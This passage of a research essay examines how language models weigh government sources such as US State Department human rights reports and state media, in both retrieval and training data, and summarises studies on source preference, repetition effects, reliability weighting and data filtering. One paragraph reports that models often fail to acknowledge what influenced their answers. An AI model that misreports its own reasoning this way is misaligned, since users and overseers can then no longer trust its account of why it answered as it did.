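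| Chapter (invented numbers) | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Old format, reports prison abuse | 4.75 | 0.88 |
| Old format, doesn't mention it | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| New format, reports prison abuse | 5 | 0.88 |
| New format, doesn't mention it | 0.92 | 0.58 |

A report of abuse is about as informative in the new format as in the old. The absence of a report used to be strong evidence that prisons were acceptable, but now it barely changes the reader's belief. Lowering the new edition's overall trust rating wouldn't solve the problem, because the reader would give too little weight to the abuses the department still reports and could still take its silence as reassurance.

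The summary line on El Salvador is an explicit claim, but readers can't use the department's record in earlier editions to judge how much weight to give it, because just a year before, the department had criticized the same government's prisons in detail.

A language model should therefore weight a report by its edition and topic as well as its publisher. The China chapter covering 2024 still has a substantial account of crimes against Uyghurs, largely consistent with previous years, so a model can use it on that subject. But it has almost no evidence about whether Chinese people could assemble freely that year. The previous edition can help with questions about 2023, but it can't establish that the same abuses continued in 2024.

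The problem will return if a later administration restores the missing sections. In a table of abuses by year, prison abuse in El Salvador might then seem to stop in 2024 and start again later. A model that learned from all the editions without tracking their dates and formats could present the gap as a real improvement followed by a relapse.

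## How do language models treat official sources that they retrieve?

When a model retrieves two conflicting passages, their named sources affect which one it follows. In controlled experiments, most models favor claims from government agencies over claims from newspapers and private individuals, although repeating the less favored source's claim can reverse this preference. Models respond much less to how reliable a particular outlet has been. Researchers ran these experiments with invented agencies, news outlets and state media, and they don't seem to have published any test in which a model must choose between a Country Report and an Amnesty report.

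### Governments first, individuals last

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave models two tables about an invented entity, such as a person, building or organization. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the entity didn't exist, the model couldn't know the answer from training. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 of these conflicts. They also invented the sources: government agencies (such as a civil registry in a fictional place), local newspapers, social media users, and people with ordinary names.

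For each conflict, they recorded the probability that the model would choose the first table's answer, once with no sources named and once with a source on each table. Source preference is the difference:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here A is the answer in the first table. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when the first table comes from a government agency and the second from a social media user (invented numbers). Its preference for the agency is the difference, 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Subtracting removes any preference for an answer that is unrelated to the source, such as a preference for a more common nationality. Because models often favor an option for its position, the researchers also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

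All 13 models favored a claim with any kind of source over one labeled "No source available." Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

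Nothing in the tables showed which version was right, so a careful reader would not have chosen one. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered," seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources. Some larger models did better. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, gave it 56% when the tables had sources. On human rights questions where the State Department and Amnesty disagree, the best-supported answer is often that the sources conflict, so models need to be able to give that answer.

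Many such questions also ask for a number, which a model can answer with a compromise. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) sets up conversations in which four sources give estimates, and measures how far the model's own estimate moves from the others toward one particular source:

source preference index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (that source's estimate − average of the others)

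If an official source reports 200 political prisoners, the other sources average 1,000, and the model answers 400, the index is (400 − 1,000) / (200 − 1,000), or 0.75. The model's answer is three-quarters of the way from the other sources' average to the official figure. An index of 0 would mean that the answer equaled that average.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency, the strongest type of source, against social media users, one of the weakest, and presented the social media claim in three ways. They measured how much the source preference changed from the ordinary case, in which each side had one table.

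| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same account | 30.0 points |
| One table, naming two accounts | 6.2 points |

When the social media claim appeared in two tables, every model favored it over the government's claim, even when both tables came from the same account and the second added no evidence. When a single table named two accounts, the models still favored the government's claim. The first and third rows contain the same evidence, two accounts against one agency, so most of the effect came from repeating the text rather than from the number of people who agreed.

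This effect could favor the Country Reports. Several websites host the same chapters, so a search program could return one passage three times alongside a single passage from Amnesty. If the results carry over, the copies would strengthen an existing preference for the government source. Repetition could also favor Amnesty if a dozen news sites quoted the same Amnesty press release. Removing exact duplicates would help, but it would miss reworded text, and news stories usually reword what they repeat.

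Newer models can sometimes respond to whether statements share an origin. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) varies the number of repetitions, speakers and "evidence roots," the separate origins behind a set of statements. Changing the roots had an effect of 75 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and 42 points on GPT-6 Sol. With the evidence arranged differently, the corresponding effect on GPT-6 Sol was only 0.7 points, so a good result on one test of copied evidence doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

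Schuster and colleagues told the older models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option, and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The researchers trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, as a student and kept another copy unchanged as its teacher. The teacher received each conflict without repetition. The student received the same conflict with one table repeated, and they trained it to match the teacher's probabilities. They also trained it to stay close to the teacher on conflicts without repetition.

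They combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility, and tested the student on source types it hadn't seen in training. When an unattributed claim appeared twice and conflicted with a government claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, or 79.2%. The student kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated claim came from social media, the effect fell by 78.3%.

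This result is promising, but it comes from one small model, and the training makes a model's preferences consistent without making them right. A model that favored a government's misleading report before the training would still favor it afterwards, and extra copies of a more accurate report would no longer change the answer. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that no single ranking of sources suits every context and that institutions "can be captured and lobbied."

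### The same story under different names

Tests with invented sources show how a model treats governments in general, but real sources also have reputations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers with real news outlets. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same content in different words, labeled each with a different outlet, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They repeated this with the names and the order changed. A model that judged only the content would choose each outlet about equally often.

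Several models had strong and predictable preferences among outlets, and where preferences were strong, models tended to rank the outlets similarly. Larger models usually had stronger preferences than smaller ones. The wording of an outlet's name could also affect the choice. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X. A State Department chapter might similarly be treated differently depending on whether the retrieved passage names the department or only the website hosting the copy.

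The preferences also depended on the subject. In tests with research papers instead of news, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the retailer Best Buy 51% of the time for groceries and 97% of the time for electronics. So models can weight a source differently by topic when its connection to the topic is obvious. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many topics. The State Department's bias is harder to recognize than a medical journal's specialty, because it depends on US relations with the country each chapter covers.

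Khan and colleagues next used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that pairs left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when the articles carried the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name, so their choices depended partly on the name.

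Telling the models not to favor any news source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Telling a model to use a particular fact worked better in a separate shopping test, where GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritize price. A developer might therefore get better results by telling a model to check whether a report covers the subject than by telling it to ignore who wrote it, though nobody seems to have tested this on human rights sources.

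Khan and colleagues measured which article a model would choose to show a user, so their results are more about how prominent a model makes a source than whether it believes the source's claims. Neither they nor Schuster and colleagues tested a model released in 2026. Newer models could have weaker preferences, or stronger ones if preferences continue to grow with model size.

### Models respond to reputation more than to accuracy

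A model's preference for well-known sources would do little harm if it matched how accurate those sources are. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in 13 models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as a country's ratio of pupils to teachers in a given year. Then they told the model that a real news outlet had given a figure, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times it, and asked again. They did this with 132 outlets that had published reliability ratings, and recorded how far each answer moved.

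The models changed their answers by almost the same amount for reliable and unreliable outlets. The size of the change was barely correlated with an outlet's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. GPT-5 was better than most of the other models at telling good figures from bad ones, but it was no better at judging outlets. The results were similar when the researchers presented the claim to two of the models as a retrieved passage.

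The two experiments compared different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found. Schuster and colleagues compared kinds of source, such as a government agency and a social media user, on questions that no model could answer from memory. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news outlets, after the models had already given their own answers. A model can therefore favor institutions over individuals but hardly distinguish careful institutions from careless ones. The State Department and Amnesty are both well-known institutions, so we can't predict from Schuster and colleagues' ranking which of them a model would favor.

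Part of the problem is that models make little use of their own estimates of a source's reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate the reliability of each outlet, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. But asking for the rating before the final answer raised the correlation between published reliability and the change in the answer to only 0.09. By contrast, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow a source more often when the prompt gives it a higher percentage of past correct answers. Models apparently make better use of a track record when the prompt states it. Nobody can supply such a percentage for the Country Reports, because the true level of abuse is unknown.

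Retrieval may also be least helpful for the countries where users most need it. The models' first answers were much more accurate for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than for other countries. Models also made better use of outside figures on the sets of questions where their first answers were already good. A user who asks about prisons in a poor country that gets little news coverage may therefore get an answer from a model that has weak prior knowledge and is worse at judging the passages it retrieves.

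### Asking a model about its preferences

A model's stated preference between sources does not always match how it weights them. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' behavior. With 15 kinds of comparison, this gave 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference went in the same direction as the behavior and was significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, it went significantly in the opposite direction. Many of these reversals involved models whose behavior had been unusual. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B had favored claims from younger people but rated older people as more credible when asked. Because the reversals include comparisons like these, they do not show that a fifth of models rate governments as credible when asked but discount them in practice.

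Khan and colleagues found similar mismatches with news outlets. GPT-4.1-Mini favored sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but favored those with more followers when choosing between stories.

*What Counts as Evidence?* found that 2026 models that were similarly good at recognizing the more reliable source differed greatly in how much that source's history affected their final choice. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares what models report about a suggestion in the prompt with the suggestion's measured influence on the answer. When a suggestion had influenced the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in only 10% of cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in 55%. However, GPT-5.5 also reported an influence in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Although these were general suggestions rather than official reports, a model's claim that it gave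 no special weight to a government source is still poor evidence that it didn't.

Unverified source labels also influence models. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models working on arithmetic adopted a wrong number more readily when the prompt attributed it to a tool rather than to the user. They also followed the number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is," although they had no evidence that a calculator existed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that a user's report of a lookup tool's result moved most models nearly as much as the tool's official output. A web page that falsely attributed a claim to the State Department might have a similar effect, though neither experiment tested government names.

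### Retrieving state media about disputed territory

The closest thing to a test with real official sources is a study of territorial disputes by Li and colleagues, who used their collection of articles from state and public media. They asked four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claimed it. Before each answer, a search program retrieved articles on the subject.

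The researchers varied the articles in two ways. They used either a country's English-language articles, which mostly address foreigners, or its articles in other languages, which mostly address its own citizens. They also retrieved articles either from one country alone, so that a question in Russian returned only articles from Russian outlets, or from all the claimants together. Testing four models under each combination made 16 settings.

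Compared with no retrieval, the models' English answers agreed with Wikipedia less often in 8 of the 16 settings, about as often in 6, and more often in 2. When the models retrieved Wikipedia articles instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 settings.

Li and colleagues treat agreement with Wikipedia as a measure of factuality, which is debatable. Wikipedia supplied both the answer key and the articles in the comparison, so a model that retrieved Wikipedia had an advantage. Asking which country a territory "belongs to" also mixes who controls it with who has a legal right to it. According to Li and colleagues, Russian media coverage of the war in Ukraine emphasizes control, while Ukrainian coverage emphasizes internationally recognized borders. A model that switched from one standard to the other could agree less with Wikipedia without getting any fact wrong.

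The experiment also had no comparison with privately owned news, so the lower agreement might come from government influence or from giving a model news articles instead of an encyclopedia. The collection includes independent public broadcasters, so the result isn't specific to state-controlled media.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question in different languages provides stronger evidence and requires no answer key. Every model answered more consistently across languages when the search drew on all the claimants' media than when it drew on one country's. Li and colleagues also measured how much more often a model agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory than in the other claimants' languages. If it agreed 60% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the measure would be 100%. For Llama and Cohere's Command-R, the measure exceeded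 100% when they retrieved one country's English-language articles.

Retrieving from several governments made the answers depend less on the user's language, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. If Wikipedia was right about most territories, the models became more consistent but less accurate. For human rights questions, retrieving both sides' reports may similarly stop one government from dominating the answer without ensuring that the answer is right.

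### How often deployed systems cite state-controlled media

Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, used a public set of questions that users had put to search-enabled versions of Gemini, Perplexity and GPT-4o, and counted citations to news outlets in the country concerned. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of these citations when users asked in the country's own language and 6.0% when they asked in English.

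Popularity alone doesn't explain the native-language figure. State-controlled outlets received about as many citations as their share of the country's news traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with similar traffic received only 61% as many as predicted. Relative to traffic, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often.

The data are thin outside a few countries. Russia and China supplied 1,726 of the 2,961 native-language citations, and Carragher and Carley attribute the difference between languages mainly to those two countries. Even so, Russian state-controlled outlets were cited less than expected from their traffic. None of the 55 citations for Hungary went to state-controlled outlets. When the researchers tested the ratio of citations to traffic with each country counted once, the result wasn't statistically significant, and they warn that statistical claims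 from this dataset are "difficult to defend."

A second dataset, based mostly on English questions, covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and Grok. None of the five cited state-controlled media more than its traffic would predict. In the median country, the ratio of citations to traffic share ranged from 0.50 for Copilot to 0.99 for Grok. An English-only audit could therefore miss a pattern that affects people who ask in Russian or Chinese.

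A citation doesn't show that a model favored a source, or even that it accepted the source's claims. A search in Chinese mostly finds pages in Chinese, and where the government restricts independent media, the search program may find few alternatives to state outlets. The model could also cite a state outlet to dispute it. Citation counts describe what users are likely to see, which depends on the search index as much as on the model.

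### Giving each source a reliability weight

If models don't take a source's record into account by themselves, a program can do it for them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system that estimates each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. It does this before any user asks a question:

1. The program gives every source a weight of 1.
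2. It takes a set of test questions and searches each source separately. A language model answers from that source's passages alone, or replies "I don't know."
3. The program discards answers that the passages don't support and groups the rest by meaning. For each question, it treats the group with the largest total weight as correct.
4. It calculates the share of each source's answers that were correct by this standard, leaving out every "I don't know."
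5. It turns these shares into new weights and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the weights stop changing.

A source's new weight is N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources and w is the share of its answers that are correct. With nine sources, one that is correct 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that is correct 20% of the time gets 0.8.

When a user asks a question, the program checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant passages. It gets an answer from each, adds up the weights of the sources that gave each answer, and returns the answer with the highest total. In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returned. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, while one with 0.89 gave November 2017. The program returned the correct answer, 2017, whereas a simple majority vote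 would have returned 2018.

The system beat ordinary retrieval in tests that used artificial sources and small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini. It also estimated the reliability of real speakers fairly well. For one politician, it estimated that 17.5% of 388 checked claims were true, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact had found 16.5% true.

The weights in Hwang and colleagues' method, like those in Fariss' model, measure agreement, not accuracy. The method works best on claims that many outlets have checked, and Hwang and colleagues say it is difficult to apply to specialized topics with few references. Human rights reports are therefore a harder case, because few organizations can investigate something like a secret prison.

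The method also doesn't penalize a source for leaving things out. If a State Department chapter omits prison conditions, the model answers "I don't know," and the question is dropped in step 4. A government could remove every embarrassing subject from its reports and still get a perfect score on the rest.

### Why one score can't represent political bias

A single reliability score also covers every country a source writes about. In an invented example, a government department is right about 95% of the 80 countries in which it has no political interest, but only 50% of the 20 countries that are its allies. An NGO is right about 80% of countries in both groups. The department's overall reliability is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50%, or 86%, so it outranks the NGO. A program that follows the higher-ranked source will therefore use the department's account even for allies.

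Lowering the department's score doesn't fix this. If that score falls below the NGO's, the program will follow the NGO everywhere and be right 80% of the time, which is worse than 86%. A program that followed the department on most countries and the NGO on the department's allies would be right 92% of the time, but no single pair of scores can produce that result.

The weight a report should get also depends on the direction of its claim. If reports are independent, the proper weight for each one is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios. In the earlier invented example of official reports on an ally and a rival, the weights would be 2.3 for "severe" and 0.6 for "not severe" for the ally, and 1.1 and 1.9 for the rival. A system with one score for the department would have to use the same weight in all four cases.

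Hwang and colleagues let users of their system decide what counts as a source, so a developer could treat the department's chapters on allies and on rivals as two sources. This would help with the first problem but not the second, because each group would still have one weight for both accusations and reassurances. It would also leave fewer test questions for estimating each weight. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that data on how reliable a source is for particular kinds of claim don't exist at scale.

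The weights also go out of date. Hwang and colleagues calculate them in advance and warn that a reliable source could suddenly start publishing unreliable material, for instance if someone hacks its account. A weight learned from older Country Reports would likewise have been applied unchanged to the edition covering 2024.

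## How does official text in the training data shape a model?

State-controlled news in the training data can make a language model more favorable to the government that controls the news, especially when users write in that government's language. This is harder to correct than the influence of a retrieved passage, because the model may no longer connect a claim with its source.

The main evidence comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that trace state text from web pages into training data and then into models' answers. Five concern China, and the sixth tests for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

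### How much Chinese web text repeats state media

Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for wording from two sets of state articles. One set held about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political ideas. The researchers counted a web page as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of the state articles. Even among the weakest matches, two human coders judged 86% and 95% of the pairs to involve copying.

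About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language pages matched, or 1.64%. Pages about soccer or the weather matched at roughly that rate. For pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, and was highest for meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The overall figure therefore understates how much of a model's training data about Chinese politics comes from the state.

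Pages matching state articles outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia's website by about 41 to 1. That comparison is uneven because it includes copies of state articles anywhere on the web, but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

Only about 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news websites. Most of the rest contained copied passages or the same official phrases, often alongside other material. A developer who blocked every known state website would still leave most of this text in the training data.

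### From memorized phrases to changed answers

CulturaX is public, but companies seldom publish their own training data. To find out whether commercial models had learned from state media, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially characteristic of the state articles. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages no more often than phrases from state media.

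The researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorize, so these rates don't measure how much state media the models remember overall. A model could also have learned a stock phrase from some other page. But the models completed some randomly chosen paragraphs from widely printed scripted articles, which is better evidence that their training data included whole articles.

A model can memorize a slogan without its answers reflecting the slogan's view, so the researchers tested whether state text changes answers. They gave extra pretraining to copies of Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese. One copy was trained on scripted news, and another on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. A third was trained on Chinese web pages that shared little wording with the state articles. After every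 6,400 documents, the researchers saved a version, trained it to follow instructions in English, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the new version's answer or the original model's was more favorable to the Chinese government.

After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its new answer was more favorable than its original one almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered, "China is a democratic country."

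The 80% figure measures how often answers moved in the government's favor, not how far, since a slightly more favorable answer counts as much as a complete reversal. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated each answer individually, and scripted news again produced the largest increase in favorable answers.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that state text can cause the change, because the researchers controlled what each copy was trained on. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in commercial models. Llama 2's training data had little other Chinese text to offset the new articles, and the articles came last, when training tends to have more influence. The effect also shrank when the researchers trained the model to follow instructions in Chinese instead of English, so a company's later training could reduce it. But they found a similar effect in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

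### The same question in two languages

The extra training changed answers most in Chinese. It had smaller effects in other languages, mainly Japanese and then Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. If commercial models learned from Chinese state media, their answers should therefore be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues first tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated both answers into one language and removed the labels, and nine research assistants then compared them. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, when it was about other countries.

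With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, which makes it easier to connect text in that language to one country's media. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, on its leaders, institutions and reputation, in the local language and in English. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favorable in the local language relative to English. For the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favorable in both languages, and the GPT models were somewhat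 less favorable in the local language.

Like a gap between State Department and Amnesty scores, a gap between a model's answers in different languages doesn't show which is more accurate. The answers might be too favorable to a government in the local language, too harsh in English, or both.

### Other explanations for the language gap

To test whether models are simply more positive about everything in certain languages, Waight and colleagues asked them about the United States and China in the languages of the 37 countries. For these questions, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although models were somewhat more favorable to China in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

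English could also be a poor standard of comparison, since English-language media may be unusually critical of authoritarian governments. The researchers repeated part of the study with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern held for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison language.

National pride is harder to rule out. People may write warmly about their own country without the government telling them to. In the Llama experiment, scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese news on similar topics, so the scripting had some effect of its own. But the other news also came from state-controlled newspapers, and even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model more favorable. Part of the language gap probably comes from Chinese text in general, which the government also influences through censorship.

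A free press might also explain some of the international pattern. Competing news outlets often attract readers with bad news, so a model could learn to be more critical of a democratic government when responding in that country's language. That would produce a correlation with press freedom even if propaganda had no effect.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more favorable answer to China than GPT-4o did for 99% of the questions. The difference appeared in both languages, so a model's political leaning can also depend on who built it, at least as much as on the language of the question.

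Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive and argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. Their case is persuasive for China, where they found the text in training data and showed that it can change a model. For the other 37 countries they have only a correlation, though their explanation predicts it.

### Do newer models show the same effects?

The researchers ran most of their tests on commercial models between late 2023 and early 2025, then repeated three of the studies on newer ones. In *Memorization Evidence*, an online companion to the paper, they tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer and larger models completed more of the state media phrases.

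Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without comments, but reused the old models' original answers. They also let the new models write up to four times as much and accepted a match anywhere in an answer, which gave those models more chances to match. Still, larger models generally memorize more, so a real increase would not be surprising.

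*Cross-National Audit*, another part of the companion site, covers nine newer models and again shows more favorable answers in the local language where the press is less free. The paper scored refusals like any other answer, but the audit leaves out every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If DeepSeek mostly refused the sensitive questions, its result mainly reflects how it answers the easier ones.

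### Independent broadcasters are disappearing from web data

State media make up a small part of English training data, and independent public broadcasters now supply very little. Li and colleagues identified state and public media by web address in FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages for training models. These outlets supplied between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl (a single sweep of the web).

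The rise in the controlled share of these pages, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, came mostly in two jumps. In late 2016, pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while pages from independent ones held steady. In the more recent jump, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking web crawlers. Pages from controlled outlets changed much less. Multiplying out the percentages for the first and last crawls shows how much this matters:

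| English crawl | Controlled pages | Independent pages | Controlled share of all English pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2013 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 | 0.14% |
| Last, 2025 | about 350,000 | about 21,000 | 0.18% |

The rise to 93% could give the impression that government propaganda had flooded the English web. In fact, controlled outlets supplied only slightly more pages in the last crawl than in the first, while about 95% of the independent pages had disappeared. (These figures use the 2025 labels.)

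Governments or allied interests control 493 of the 588 outlets and media groups listed in State Media Monitor's *The World's State and Public Media Database* (2026), which leaves few independent ones. A training dataset can therefore lose much of its independent public media if a few large public broadcasters block crawlers.

Counting state media pages by web address misses copies on other sites. Counted this way, state media supplied 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb's multilingual collection, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX by matching text. The two collections differ, but copying probably explains much of the gap. The share of all pages is also a poor guide to the share on any one subject, since most web pages aren't about politics. Li and colleagues suggest a share of news pages would be more informative.

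In languages with little text online, state media can be a major source. They supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. But a high share doesn't always mean government control. State media also supplied 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and all of those came from independent outlets.

### Removing official text

A developer can respond by leaving the text out, as the Latvian company Tilde did with Russian-language data for TildeOpen, a model that supports 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain in *TildeOpen LLM* that Russian state-controlled media fill the public web with propaganda and falsehoods, which then reach language models.

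They first used blacklists to remove websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, including sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strong anti-Western sentiment, so they used a topic model to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. The filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

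The topic filter can catch propaganda that other websites have copied, which a blacklist can't. But it can't separate propaganda from other writing on the same subject. A Russian-language investigation of war crimes in Ukraine or testimony from gay men whom the police had tortured could easily fall into a deleted group. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only about 1% of Russian pages in one of the collections Tilde used, so most of the deleted documents probably came from other publishers, although some may have repeated state text.

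Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated the model on grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge. Those tests don't measure whether the filter made its answers about Russia or Ukraine more accurate. The blacklist also reflects an official judgment, because a regulator in one country helped decide which of another country's outlets to exclude from the training data.

### What a model loses when developers filter

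A model that was never trained on a government's claims will have trouble explaining or rebutting them. In a case study of Crimea, Li and colleagues found that Russian state media said the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media said Russia "annexed" it. A model trained only on the second version could give a defensible answer about Crimea's legal status. But it might not recognize the first as the Russian government's position when a user repeated it, or be able to explain why Russians who follow state news see the matter differently.

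Biased outlets also report facts. Russian and Ukrainian state media agree that Russia seized three Ukrainian vessels near the Kerch Strait on November 25, 2018, and detained more than 20 sailors. They disagree about whether the vessels had crossed the border illegally. Because the two governments are enemies, the agreement between their media is good evidence that the seizure and detentions happened, and filtering out either side's coverage would remove that evidence.

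Removing the Country Reports would cause similar losses. Training would no longer cover the State Department's admissions about friendly governments, such as the one about Colombian soldiers who worked with paramilitaries. Removing only the edition covering 2024 would be a smaller loss, but training would omit the department's sudden change of position on Salvadoran prisons, and the model would answer questions about that change poorly unless it retrieved the El Salvador chapter.

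### Giving official text less weight

A developer could also keep official text but show it to the model less often. If controlled outlets supply a share s of the pages, and the developer includes each of their pages w times as often as other pages, their new share is:

new share = (w × s) / (1 − s + w × s)

State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and 58.5% of those pages come from outlets labeled as controlled. Controlled outlets therefore supply 0.178 × 0.585, or 10.4%, of all Uyghur pages. Halving their weight reduces their share to 0.052 / (0.896 + 0.052), or 5.5%. This is slightly more than half of 10.4% because the total amount of text shrinks too.

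The last column of this table applies the same weights to an invented political topic on which controlled outlets supply half the pages:

| Weight on controlled pages | Share of all Uyghur pages | Share on the invented topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 10.4% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 0 (removal) | 0% | 0% |

Halving the weight of controlled outlets still leaves them with a third of the text on the topic where their influence matters most. A developer could choose weights by topic, but would need to classify the pages first.

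The 10.4% is also rough, and the true share could be higher, because none of the Uyghur state media pages had an independent label and the 41.5% that weren't labeled as controlled seem to have had no label at all. The "controlled" label also covers Radio Free Asia, which has long reported in Uyghur on Chinese abuses, so it doesn't always mean controlled by Beijing. If Radio Free Asia's pages are among the 10.4%, cutting the weight of all controlled outlets would reduce the influence of both the Chinese government's account and one of its main critics.

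Halving a source's share of the training data might not halve its influence. In the Llama experiment, the first 6,400 scripted articles already had a large effect, so a model could absorb a government's position from a fraction of the available text. That experiment alone isn't enough to predict how much developers would need to down-weight a source in a commercial model.

Developers already weight sources without meaning to. Li and colleagues' English collection contains 79 million state media pages, but only 21 million remain when they keep one copy per web address. A model trained on every crawl would see the average page nearly four times. Repeating text on purpose can also weight sources unintentionally. Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text in smaller languages up to 2.5 times to make their model better at those languages. Doing this in Uyghur would also repeat the state's articles,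 which would make a model more likely to memorize them.

### Labeling sources and teaching reliability

Removal and down-weighting change how much official text a model trains on, but they don't help it learn who said what. A developer could help it do so by putting a short label before each document, such as "US State Department, chapter on El Salvador covering 2024, released August 2025." In pretraining, the model could then learn that certain claims tend to follow certain labels. It would have a better chance of treating "no credible reports" as the department's statement rather than as a fact about El Salvador. Dates would also help it distinguish the shortened chapters from the fuller ones of earlier years.

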